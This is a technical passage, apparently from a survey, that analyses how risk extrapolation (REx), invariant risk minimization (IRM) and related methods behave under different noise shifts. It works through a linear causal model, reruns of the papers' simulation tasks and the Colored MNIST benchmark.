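If only vY changes, REx again returns the causal predictor. The correction fails if v1 changes too. In Example 1, the adjusted risks are equal only if (a + b)(a + b − 2) + b(b − 2) = 0. Both are then b², which is lowest at b = 0, where a is 0 or 2. REx therefore predicts either zero or twice the cause. Either way, its risks are 20 and 40, compared with 10 and 20 for the causal predictor. This baseline also failed in the REx paper's simulations.

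The variance of Y minus the risk is the variance that a predictor explains, so this version of REx favors predictors that explain the same amount of variance in every environment. The variance explained by the causal predictor is v1, which changes whenever the variance of the cause changes.

The third candidate is the lowest risk that any linear predictor can achieve in the environment, vY·v2/(vY + v2). The adjusted risk is then the regret, which is how much worse a predictor does than the best one for that environment. The regret of the causal predictor is

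vY − vY·v2/(vY + v2) = vY²/(vY + v2)

Suppose we subtract the risk of the best predictor in each environment as the noise baseline. With v2 = 1, the causal predictor's risk minus this baseline is 0.5 at vY = 1 and 3.2 at vY = 4, so REx still rejects the causal predictor. The best predictor in each environment uses X2, so its risk is a poor measure of the noise that remains when we use only the cause.

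The table gives the coefficients a and b that REx returns with each baseline. Variances not mentioned are 1.

| Difference between the training environments | No baseline | vY | Variance of Y | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 takes any two values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| v2 = 1 and 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| vY = 1 and 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.32, 0.68 |
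| v1 = vY = 10 and 20 (Example 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 or 2, 0 | 0.07, 0.93 |

Both observable baselines also make REx worse in cases where it needed no repair. With the variance of Y as the baseline, REx chooses a predictor with a risk of v1 + 1/2 when only v1 changes, although X1/2 + X2/2 has a risk of 1/2. With the regret baseline, REx keeps some weight on X2 even when only v2 changes, the case where plain REx finds the causal predictor.

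### Baselines in worst-case objectives

Group DRO with baselines minimises the largest adjusted risk instead of equalising the adjusted risks. With the variance of Y as the baseline, it maximises the smallest explained variance. This objective is called maximin, and Arjovsky and colleagues take it from earlier work in statistics. In Example 1, the environment with u = 10 has less variance to explain, so maximin returns the best predictor for that environment, with a = 1/11 and b = 10/11, whereas group DRO without baselines gave b = 20/21.

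No other constant baselines would help group DRO here. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, group DRO's solution for any such baselines is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks with nonnegative weights. In Example 1, every such average is minimized at a value of b between 10/11 and 20/21, so changing the baselines only moves the solution within that range.

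Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret. They illustrate the advantage with two distributions, one that always yields 0.1 and one that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean must be estimated as either 0.3 or 0.6. The squared-error risks of 0.3 are 0.04 and 0.29, and those of 0.6 are 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the largest risk selects 0.6, because noise in the second distribution adds 0.25 to the risk of either estimate. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

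Minimax regret can also make the worse choice. In one example, three predictors have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 in one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another. Minimax regret selects the second predictor because its risk is slightly lower than the third's in the first distribution, although the third has less than half the second's risk in the other.

Subtracting the lowest risk removes the noise only if the same predictor is best in every environment. If X1 is the only feature, the regret of a·X1 is (a − 1)²·v1, and minimax regret returns a = 1 however much vY changes. If X2 is added and vY is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, minimax regret returns the same predictor as REx with the regret baseline. This predictor has a regret of about 0.07 in both environments, but its risk is about 47 if v2 then rises to 100 and vY is 1.

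Agarwal and Zhang allow Y to change in any way, provided that each test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution with weights of at most some constant B. The regret of the trained predictor then exceeds the best possible worst-case regret by an amount that shrinks in proportion to B/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The user has to specify the family of reweightings in advance. The guarantee does not cover large increases in noise, because a normal distribution with a larger variance gives extreme values unboundedly more weight than one with a smaller variance.

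### Regret within a representation, and calibration

Agarwal and Zhang write one interpretation of IRM as minimising the pooled risk while keeping the regret in every environment below some ε. Whether the causal predictor meets this constraint depends on which predictors it is compared with. If we compare it with the best predictor on all features, it meets the constraint in the environments with vY = 1 and vY = 4 only if ε is at least 3.2. IRM's original constraint compares a classifier only with others on the same representation. If the representation is X1, the causal predictor is the best of these, so its regret is zero for every vY.

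IRMv1 narrows the comparison to rescaled copies of the prediction. For squared error, the regret relative to the best rescaled copy is

(E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)])² / E[f(X)²]

The regret of a predictor f in an environment is its risk minus the lowest risk that rescaling f can achieve there. For squared error, this equals (E[f(Y − f)])² / E[f²], and the IRMv1 penalty is four times the numerator. For the predictor X2, the regret is 1/3 when all noise variances are 1 and 1/6 when vY = 4. Neither is zero, so IRMv1 rejects X2. IRM can therefore be seen as using a baseline that depends on the predictor, which is why it tolerates changes in vY that no observable constant baseline handles in general.

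A closely related condition is calibration in every environment. A predictor is calibrated if the mean of Y, among all cases that receive a given prediction, equals that prediction:

Eₑ[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The causal predictor stays calibrated however much the noise variance of Y changes, because calibration concerns only the mean. Calibration implies the IRMv1 condition, and the two are equivalent if the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, so the earlier non-causal predictor X2 − 0.113·X1 is also calibrated.

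In other cases calibration is stricter than the IRMv1 test. It rejects two predictors from earlier examples that passed that test: 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 with binary features, and X1/3 + (2/3)·X2 with a changed intercept. But checking calibration takes more data, because we have to estimate the mean of Y at each level of the prediction in each environment instead of estimating one average.

Tolerance for noise mostly disappears when the target is binary, because the mean of a binary variable determines its variance. Suppose Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its cause X1 agrees with it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The mean of Y when X1 = 1 is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The extra label noise has changed the mean, so a predictor based on X1 can't be calibrated in both environments and violates IRM's constraint.

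### Quantile risk minimization

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats the training and test environments as random draws from one distribution. A predictor's risk then has a distribution too, and the method minimises its α-quantile. For α = 0.9, this is the level that the risk stays below in 90% of environments, and for α = 1 it is the worst-case risk.

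Their algorithm, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), estimates the distribution of risks from the training environments and smooths it, so that it extends beyond the largest training risk. If we use a normal distribution for this estimate, the objective is

mean of the risks + z·(standard deviation of the risks)

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Raising α puts more weight on the differences between risks, as in V-REx.

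In the three-variable model with v1 = vY = 1 and v2 = 1 and 3, the minimum is at b = 1/(3 + √2·z). This gives b = 1/3 at α = 0.5, 0.21 at α = 0.9 and 0.16 at α = 0.99. Reducing b to 0.1 requires a quantile that the risk exceeds in only about one in 2.7 million environments. We can't reliably estimate such rare cases from two training environments, so α can't be interpreted as a probability near the causal limit. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of α is less precise when there are few environments.

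If vY changes instead, EQRM's coefficient b moves towards the effect as α increases. With vY equal to 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and the other variances equal to 1, b rises from 2/3 at α = 0.5 to 0.84 at α = 0.99.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, as α approaches 1, EQRM converges to the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks. They show that this is the causal predictor when Y is a linear function of observed causes plus noise, the loss is the squared error, and the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. They note that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs this last condition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the result in the same conditional form.

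The remaining condition replaces the specific interventions in Theorem 1 of the REx paper. In the three-variable model, it requires that the causal predictor be the only one for which

(a + b − 1)²·v1 + b(b − 2)·vY + b²·v2

is the same in every environment and not above zero. This is the adjusted risk with the true noise variance as the baseline. The condition fails if vY = 1 and (v1, v2) changes from (1, 4) to (4, 1), since X1 + X2/6 has the value −1/6 in both environments. The theorem doesn't need normal noise or linear equations for the features.

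Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on the three-variable model with v1 = 1, vY = 2 and a different v2 in each of 1,000 environments. Its coefficients approached those of the causal predictor as α approached 1. The noise of Y did not vary across environments, so the test could not reveal the weakness that EQRM shares with REx.

At moderate values of α, EQRM has a different guarantee, which allows Y to change in any way as long as new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Estimating the quantile accurately requires many environments and many examples in each. On photographs from camera traps, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing, EQRM at α = 0.99 had a mean test risk of 0.99 and a highest risk of 3.55, compared with 1.31 and 5.25 for ERM. At α = 0.75, however, EQRM's highest risk was 5.45, slightly higher than ERM's.

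### Causal regularization and general noise interventions

Causal regularization compares how the prediction error relates to each feature. It builds on the causal Dantzig, an estimator that looks for coefficients at which the average product of each feature with the error is the same in every environment. In the three-variable model, these products are

E[X1·(Y − f)] = (1 − a − b)·v1

E[X2·(Y − f)] = (1 − a − b)·v1 + (1 − b)·vY − b·v2

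For the causal predictor, they are 0 and vY. If vY is fixed and both v1 and v2 change, two environments are enough to identify the causal predictor. This holds for the change in (v1, v2) from (1, 4) to (4, 1), where REx and IRM both kept some weight on X2. But if vY and v2 change by dY and d2, the solution has b = dY/(dY + d2), so a change in the target's noise again puts weight on the effect, X2.

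Small differences between the environments make the estimate unstable. If v2 rises only from 1 to 1.01, a sampling error of 0.01 in one product can move b by about 1. Even with perfect estimates, the causal predictor may be less accurate than necessary when future changes are moderate. Causal regularization is therefore designed as a compromise between ordinary least squares and the causal solution.

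Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, develop a similar method called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). It minimises

minₑ Rₑ(f) + γ·Σₑ ωₑ·(Rₑ(f) − minₑ Rₑ(f))

where the weights ωₑ sum to 1. Setting γ = 0 gives least squares in the environment with the lowest risk, and γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data. With two equally weighted environments, this is exactly the MM-REx objective with λmin = 1 − γ/2.

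DRIG allows the noise of every variable to change, including that of Y and hidden variables, but the linear coefficients must stay fixed. It also needs a reference environment with the smallest noise, meaning that subtracting its matrix of noise second moments from that of any other environment leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. According to Shen and colleagues, a closely related version of causal regularization by Kennerberg and Wit excludes interventions on the target and on hidden variables.

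DRIG allows changes in Y, but it does not necessarily find the causal predictor when Y changes. In the three-variable model, it returns the least-squares predictor for an environment in which each variance has increased γ times as much as it did on average in training. Suppose all variances are 1 in the reference environment, and vY is 3 in the other. With γ = 9, DRIG returns the least-squares predictor for vY = 10, which has b = 10/11. This predictor's risk at vY = 10 is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal predictor. If v2 rises to 100 instead, its risk is about 83. The guarantee covers stronger changes of the kinds that occurred in training, and v2 did not change there.

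DRIG is more clearly useful when there is a hidden common cause. In the earlier example, a hidden H affects both X1 and Y. If v1 rises from 1 in the first environment to 4 in the second, the average product of X1 and the error of the prediction a·X1 changes from 3 − 2a to 6 − 5a. These averages are equal only at a = 1, the true causal coefficient, and a change in vY does not affect them. REx also finds a = 1 if vY is the same in both environments. IRM returns the zero predictor because no single nonzero slope is best in both environments.

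Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, in *CRUSH*, a 2026 abstract, extend causal regularization to two shifted environments without assuming that either is a low-noise reference. The difference between the two risks may then have a saddle point instead of a minimum. The change in (v1, v2) from (1, 4) to (4, 1) shows why. With vY fixed, the risk in the second environment minus the risk in the first is

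3·(a + b − 1)² − 3·b²

This difference is zero along two lines in the plane of a and b, and REx accepts every predictor on them. The causal predictor is the saddle point where the lines cross. Berarducci and colleagues characterise the causal predictor as a stationary point of a generalised risk difference, and they report a closed-form solution between least squares and the causal predictor. They claim risk guarantees with few assumptions about the shifts. The stationary point of the ordinary risk difference, though, is the causal predictor only if the noise of Y stays fixed, and otherwise it gives X2 some weight.

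### When the target's mean changes

REx and IRM both exclude interventions that change the coefficients in the equation for the target Y. *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) studies these interventions. Its main observation is that any change in the mechanism of Y also affects the variables that Y causes. The change is therefore visible in the relations between the features, which we can measure in a new environment without labels.

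In the three-variable model, let the coefficient of X1 in the equation for Y be c, which may differ between environments. The best linear prediction of X2 from X1 is c·X1, so the features alone reveal c. The best linear prediction of Y from both features is

[v2·E(X2 | X1) + vY·X2] / (vY + v2)

The coefficient c enters only through E(X2 | X1). If we estimate E(X2 | X1) separately in each environment and treat it as an extra feature, the weights on it and on X2 are the same for every c, which is called the invariant matching property.

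When all variances equal 1, both weights are 1/2 and the risk is 1/2 for every c. At c = 5, the predictor that ERM and REx learn from c = 1 and c = 2 has a risk of about 2.9, and the old causal rule, which predicts X1, has a risk of 17.

The weights depend on vY and v2. If these change, we can predict Y by E(X2 | X1) alone, which equals c·X1 and has a risk of vY. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) gives conditions for changes in coefficients and in noise variance. For a change in noise variance, it is sufficient to predict a direct effect of Y from all features that are not effects of Y, provided that this direct effect is not an effect of another direct effect of Y. Predicting X2 from X1 meets this condition.

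To learn the weights, we need training environments that differ enough. If c is the same in all of them, E(X2 | X1) is a fixed multiple of X1, and a regression can't separate the two. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) describes this problem as multicollinearity and uses the matching property to look for the causes of Y. This approach therefore gets information from changes in the target's mechanism, which can make REx and IRM fail.

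With many features, one feature can be predicted from others in many ways, and most of these predictions may not help. *Generalized Invariant Matching Property via LASSO* (2023) selects among them with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The selected predictions tended to satisfy the matching property. In the three-variable model, the prediction of X1 from X2 does not satisfy the property, because its slope depends on c in a way that doesn't match the change in Y.

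Invariant matching requires unlabelled data from each new environment and at least one observed effect of Y. The mechanism from Y to that effect must also be stable. Suppose the coefficient of Y in the equation for X2 doubles while the equation for Y stays the same, with c = 1. The slope of X2 on X1 rises to 2, just as it would if c had doubled. Predicting Y by E(X2 | X1) then gives 2·X1, and the risk rises from 1 to 2.

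## Simulations in which the true causal coefficients are known

The algebra assumes unlimited data and exact solutions. Simulations use finite samples and ordinary optimisation, but we still know the true coefficients, so we can measure how close each method comes to the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues designed eight linear tasks for this purpose, and Krueger and colleagues reran them with REx.

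### The eight tasks

The tasks extend the three-variable model. X1 becomes a group of ten causal features, and X2 becomes a group of ten anticausal features. There are three training environments with 1,000 examples each. A number e, which is 0.2, 2 or 5, sets the standard deviation of the noises that vary, so their variances range from 0.04 to 25. The eight tasks combine three choices:

- Either the target's noise or the noise of the anticausal features varies with e.
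- A hidden variable either affects X1, Y and X2 or is absent.
- The learner sees either the features themselves or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix mixes them so that each observed feature combines causes and effects.

Two errors describe each result. The causal error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true coefficients of X1. The non-causal error measures the size of the estimated coefficients of X2, which should all be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as a norm, and Krueger and colleagues report an average square. In the three-variable model, the two errors are (a − 1)² and b². We need both because a predictor that always returns zero has a non-causal error of zero, but its causal error is the average square of the true coefficients.

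The simulated equations are linear and have the same coefficients in every environment, and only the noise differs. The theory assumes these conditions, so the simulations can test whether a method finds the causal predictor with limited data and a finite penalty, but not whether real data meet the conditions.

### Which noises vary

The two papers use opposite names for the tasks. In the text of the IRM paper, the target's noise varies with e in the "homoskedastic" tasks and the noise of X2 varies in the "heteroskedastic" tasks, which is the reverse of what the names suggest. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the target's noise varies in the heteroskedastic tasks. A public version of the simulation code matches the REx paper, so the IRM paper's text probably swaps the definitions by mistake. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also uses "domain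 homoskedasticity" to mean that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. To avoid confusion, the names here are "target-noise tasks" and "effect-noise tasks".

Krueger and colleagues analyse cases where only one variance changes, but in the code the noise of X1 also grows with e in all eight tasks. The predictions from the algebra therefore need to be rechecked.

In the target-noise tasks, v1 and vY grow together while v2 stays at 1, as in Example 1 of the IRM paper. REx should use only the effects, and IRM should return the causal predictor. In the effect-noise tasks, vY stays at 1 while v1 = k·e² and v2 = e², where k is a constant. In the three-variable model, the risk is then

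[k·(a + b − 1)² + b²]·e² + (1 − b)²

The risks are equal only if b = 0 and a = 1, so REx should find the causal predictor. IRM should find it too. With more features, each square becomes a sum of squares, and the same conclusions hold if there is no hidden variable.

The differences in X1's variance across environments help IRM in the target-noise tasks. If all coefficients were 1 and the variance of X1 were 25 in every environment, IRM would return a non-causal predictor close to X2, as it did earlier with v1 = 10.

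### IRM compared with ERM and ICP

Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM estimated both causal and non-causal coefficients most accurately in all eight tasks. In most cases, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP's errors were large for causal coefficients and small for non-causal ones because it rejected most features as causes.

ERM does worse in the target-noise tasks than in the effect-noise tasks. With all coefficients equal to 1, the algebra gives b = 0.91 for ERM in the target-noise tasks, and both errors are about 0.82. In the effect-noise tasks, the noisiest environments already keep ERM from relying much on X2, so b is 0.09 and both errors are about 0.009. A low error in these tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a penalty for differences between environments was needed.

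The result for ICP also agrees with the algebra, in which ICP returns no causes when the target's noise varies. ICP also returns no causes when there is a hidden variable whose size grows with e. When the features are scrambled, no subset of them consists of only the causes. ICP should therefore succeed in only one of the eight tasks, the one where the noise of the effects varies, there is no hidden variable and the features are unscrambled.

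Arjovsky and colleagues chose the strength of IRM's penalty using the environment with e = 5, which complicates the comparison. If they picked the strength with the lowest prediction error there, the choice would help IRM in the effect-noise tasks and hurt it in the target-noise tasks. With all coefficients again equal to 1, least squares fitted to the environments with e = 0.2 and e = 2 has a risk of 3.2 at e = 5 in both kinds of task. The causal predictor's risk at e = 5 is 1 in the effect-noise task but 25 in the target-noise task. Choosing by prediction error would therefore favour a weak penalty in the target-noise tasks, where ERM most needs correcting.

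### The rerun with REx

Krueger and colleagues used the same settings but ran only seven trials. They compared IRM with plain REx and with REx after subtracting the variance of Y from each risk. The table shows the causal error followed by the non-causal error. For the scrambled tasks it shows only the causal error, because the paper reports a non-causal error of exactly zero for every method.

| Noise that varies | Hidden variable | Features | IRM | REx | REx with Var(Y) baseline |
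|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | No | Unscrambled | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.008 | 0.82, 1.42 |
| Effects | No | Scrambled | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| Effects | Yes | Unscrambled | 0.004, 0.006 | 0.004, 0.004 | 0.92, 1.11 |
| Effects | Yes | Scrambled | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| Target | No | Unscrambled | 0.005, 0.10 | 0.039, 19.2 | 0.77, 1.04 |
| Target | No | Scrambled | 0.039 | 7.8 | 0.86 |
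| Target | Yes | Unscrambled | 0.010, 0.10 | 0.078, 46.7 | 1.06, 0.99 |
| Target | Yes | Scrambled | 0.051 | 8.4 | 1.03 |

The zeros in the scrambled tasks are a default value in the public code, so they don't mean that the methods ignored the effects. The code counts a coefficient as non-causal only if its true value is exactly zero. Arjovsky and colleagues write that they unscramble the coefficients before measuring the errors, but the code compares the scrambled coefficients directly. After scrambling, essentially none of the true coefficients is zero, so the code has no errors to average and returns zero.

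The causal error in a scrambled task is then an average over all the coefficients. An orthogonal matrix preserves the total squared error, so this average should be close to the mean of the two errors in the matching unscrambled task. For REx in the target-noise task without a hidden variable, that mean is 9.6 and the reported scrambled error is 7.8. For the baseline in the last pair of tasks, both are 1.03. The agreement is sometimes worse (for REx in the last pair, the mean is 23.4 and the scrambled error is 8.4), but the tasks use random draws and the uncertainties are large. The scrambled results, like the unscrambled ones, therefore support the conclusion that REx fails when the target's noise varies.

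### The size of the coefficients

If all true coefficients were 1 in the target-noise tasks, REx should return a = 0 and b = 1, so its causal and non-causal errors should both be 1. The reported errors are instead 0.039 and 19.2. The small causal error makes it look at first as if REx almost found the causal coefficients.

Small true coefficients would explain both numbers. In the IRM paper, the coefficients are random draws from a normal distribution. The public code can either set them to 1 or draw them with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by default it uses five features of each kind instead of ten. The target is a sum of five variables, so when the coefficients are drawn, each causal coefficient is a sum of five draws and its square averages 0.05. A predictor that ignores the causes would therefore have a causal error of about 0.05, close to REx's 0.039 and 0.078.

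The non-causal error also agrees with the algebra, which predicts that REx drops the causes and uses the effects. REx sets b = 1/w2, where w2 is the coefficient of Y in the equation for X2, so b² is 19.2 when w2 is about 0.23. The error is very large mostly because of the scale of the features.

REx's large coefficients on the effects still make its predictions poor. With five anticausal features whose noise variance is 1, an average squared coefficient of 19.2 adds about 96 to the risk in every environment. The causal predictor's risk is 0.2, 20 and 125 in the three environments. REx is therefore much less accurate than the causal predictor in the two quieter environments, where a predictor that always returns zero would also do better than REx. If the noise variance of the effects rose to 100, they would add about 9,600 to REx's risk and about 50 to IRM's.

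IRM's non-causal error of 0.10 is far smaller than 19.2, but it is twice the average square of the true causal coefficients, if those are as small as the REx results suggest. Krueger and colleagues did not include ERM in this comparison. If e = 5 served only to choose the penalty, least squares on the other two environments would have an expected non-causal error of about 0.14, so IRM's penalty may have contributed little to its result. The rerun is good evidence that REx fails when the target's noise varies, but weaker evidence that IRM corrects the problem.

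In the unscrambled effect-noise tasks, both methods have causal errors of 0.001 to 0.004. These errors are far below 0.05, so the methods did not succeed merely by making every coefficient small.

### The variance baseline

Subtracting the variance of Y as a baseline gives REx causal errors between 0.77 and 1.06 and unscrambled non-causal errors between 0.99 and 1.42. It makes REx much worse in the effect-noise tasks, which REx solves without a baseline. In the target-noise tasks, it lowers the non-causal error from 19.2 to 1.04 but raises the causal error from 0.039 to 0.77.

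According to the algebra, the baseline should fail in the effect-noise tasks because the noise of X1 varies, but this does not explain why its errors are so large. With small random coefficients and no hidden variable, equal adjusted risks in the effect-noise task would limit the non-causal error to about 0.1 on average, far below the reported 1.42. Training probably did not reach the exact solution. The errors are similar in all eight tasks and close to those of a predictor that gives every feature a coefficient of 1, so the optimiser may have stalled near its starting values. The results are a poor test of the baseline, although they show that it was unusable with this training procedure.

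### Hidden variables

Adding the hidden variable changes the results only a little in the effect-noise tasks. For both methods, the causal error rises from 0.001 to 0.004 when the features are unscrambled. Krueger and colleagues conclude that REx can handle hidden confounders, but the confounding in the public code is mild.

The hidden variable's coefficients are small, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The hidden variable also grows with e at the same rate as the noise of X1, so its share of X1 and the slope of Y on X1 stay the same as e changes. This slope differs from the true causal coefficient, but a method that looks for a stable slope has no basis for rejecting it. The resulting causal error averages about 0.0025, close to the observed increase of 0.003.

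Confounding is much harder to handle when the two do not grow together. In the earlier example with a hidden H, only the noise of X1 changed, and IRM returned the zero predictor. The simulations don't include such a case, so their results don't show that IRM can recover causal coefficients under hidden confounding in general.

The hidden variable also generally prevents the risks from being exactly equal. It adds noise to Y that grows with e, and using X2 to cancel this noise adds other noise that also grows with e. REx can still do well in the effect-noise tasks because the effects become much noisier as e increases. The target-noise tasks lack this advantage, and REx's non-causal error in them with the hidden variable is 46.7, with a reported uncertainty of 11.7.

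### Later simulations

The environments in these tasks differ greatly, since the largest noise variance is 625 times the smallest. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) measures the same two errors in linear simulations with more similar environments. It compares IRMv1 with two modified versions, v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1. The table again gives the causal error followed by the non-causal error.

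| Values of e | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.68, 0.41 | 0.60, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.31 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0.99, 0.52 | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.27 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.18, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.37 |

All three methods had their highest causal error with five environments, which covered the narrowest range of noise. More environments therefore don't help if they are too similar. Both modified versions had lower average errors than IRMv1, but the uncertainties were large. In the last row, for example, the causal error was 1.18 ± 0.42 for IRMv1 and 0.74 ± 0.54 for mm-IRMv1. If the true coefficients are 1, a causal error of 1 is no better than always predicting zero.

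*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) tries to measure stability without knowing the true coefficients. Its criterion compares the average prediction in one environment with a reweighted average from another. Tang and Liu divide the total squared difference by the same quantity for ERM, so ERM always scores 1 and a perfectly stable representation scores 0. They note that a representation that discards all the features also scores 0, so the criterion must be read alongside prediction accuracy.

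The criterion is also uninformative in linear tasks like these. Every variable has mean zero, so every linear prediction averages zero in all environments, with or without reweighting. The numerator and denominator are therefore both zero, and any score estimated from a finite sample reflects only sampling error. When the simulation provides the true coefficients, comparing the estimated coefficients with them is more informative.

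## Image and control tasks with planted spurious features

Researchers can plant a spurious feature in images, control how strongly it is linked to the target, and test a neural network classifier on images where the link is reversed. They use this test because the network has no coefficients to compare with true ones. Colored MNIST is the best-known task of this kind for REx and IRM.

### How Colored MNIST works

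MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a problem with two classes in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the target Y.
3. Copy Y and flip the copy with a probability p that depends on the environment. In the two training environments, p is 0.2 and 0.1. In the test environment, it is 0.9.
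4. Colour the image red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit is a cause of Y here because the label comes from the digit, although reading digits is usually an anticausal task. Colour is an effect of Y, and only the way it depends on Y differs between environments. The task therefore resembles the three-variable model with a change in v2 alone, where both REx and IRM return the causal predictor.

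The table gives the error rates of a rule that uses only colour and a rule that uses only shape.

| Rule | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Colour is useful to ERM because it is wrong for only 15% of the pooled training images. In both training environments, colour is more likely to be right when it disagrees with shape, so the most accurate predictions ignore shape. The design needs the flipped labels because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly.

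### Why equal risks rule out colour

For a fixed predictor, the expected risk is a linear function of p, since p is just the share of images whose colour doesn't match the label. The two training risks therefore determine the risk in every other environment. For the test environment,

R(0.9) = 8·R(0.2) − 7·R(0.1)

For the colour rule's error rate, this gives 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. MM-REx with λmin = −7 includes this weighted sum and also the sum with the weights swapped, which corresponds to p = −0.6 and so to no real environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a straight line through the training risks accurately predicted the measured risks in test environments with other values of p. Increasing the V-REx penalty flattened this line, raising the risk in environments similar to the training ones and lowering it in those with the opposite link between colour and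 label.

If the training risks are equal, the line is flat. Suppose the predictor's log-odds are u·S + w·C, where S and C are the labels that shape and colour suggest, each coded as +1 or −1. The expected loss is then lower on images with a matching colour than on the others if w is positive, and higher if w is negative, so equal risks require w = 0. The best remaining predictor follows the shape with 75% confidence and has a cross-entropy of 0.56 in every environment.

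A rule that predicts the label from colour with 85% confidence has risks of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training environments. The shape rule has a lower V-REx objective than this one only if the penalty weight β is large, above about 37.

Colored MNIST also meets the strict noise assumption of the REx theorems, because the label is equally uncertain for every digit. The same design avoids a weakness of IRMv1. With squared error, the non-causal solutions that IRMv1 allowed in an earlier example don't exist when the stable feature agrees with the label only 75% of the time.

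### Accuracy and tuning

Krueger and colleagues kept the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty. The table gives the accuracies in percent. Krueger and colleagues call group DRO "risk interpolation".

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
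| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible shape rule | 75 | 75 |

The accuracy of a rule that used only colour would fall by 75 percentage points between training and test, from 85% to 10%. ERM's accuracy fell by 70 points, IRM's by 3.9 and V-REx's by 2.8. REx and IRM therefore removed most of the reliance on colour, although they still scored four to seven points below the network trained without colour. Group DRO failed because it minimises the risk in the environment with p = 0.2, where colour is still the better feature.

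V-REx's lead of 1.8 points over IRM is smaller than the standard deviation of IRM's ten runs, which was 2.5 points. More importantly, the settings came from tuning on the test environment. Krueger and colleagues strike through the affected scores and call the task unsuitable for benchmarking. They present the results only to show that REx and IRM can ignore a spurious feature when properly tuned. The early workshop version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* has the same warning.

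Tuning on held-out images from the training environments wouldn't solve the problem. It would select a weak penalty or none, because the colour rule scores 85% on those images and the shape rule scores at most 75%.

Arjovsky and colleagues checked IRM's constraint more directly by plotting the probability of each label against the network's output in each environment. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but still differed at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few images had such outputs for IRM to match the curves there.

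They also acknowledge that methods matching the distribution of the representation given the label could do equally well here. Those methods work because the mix of digits and the class shares are the same in every environment, and would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### Covariate shift and limited capacity

A change in the mix of digits is a covariate shift in the cause. Krueger and colleagues expect REx to help with this kind of shift if the model has too little capacity.

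They illustrate this with a model that encounters "costly" and "cheap" inputs and has to guess which kind it has. A correct guess costs nothing. A wrong guess costs 4 if the input is costly and 2 if it is cheap. If a share q of the inputs is costly, and the model guesses "costly" with probability g whatever the input, the risk is

4q(1 − g) + 2(1 − q)g

Suppose q is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. ERM produces a model that always predicts "cheap", with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. Group DRO produces the same model, and so does IRM, since "cheap" is the best constant prediction in both environments. But if q later rises to 0.9, the model's risk rises to 3.6.

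REx requires the risk to be the same for every q, which gives g = 2/3 and a risk of 4/3. This guess also has the lowest worst-case risk over all q. MM-REx returns this guess once λmin is below −4/3, because the extrapolated share of costly inputs then exceeds 1/3, above which "costly" is the better guess.

This protection raises REx's risk in both training environments, so it is useful only if high-loss inputs may become much more common. The example also depends on the model being unable to tell the inputs apart. A model with enough capacity would predict correctly every time, and its risk would be zero for every q.

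Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on three variants of Colored MNIST, which add covariate shift to the changing link between label and colour:

- Class imbalance changes the share of low digits, 0 to 4.
- Digit imbalance changes the mix of digits within each class.
- Colour imbalance uses two versions of each colour and changes their mix.

An ideal shape rule has the same risk under all three. A real network recognises some digits better than others, so its risk depends on the mix of digits. The REx penalty therefore favours improvement on the harder digits.

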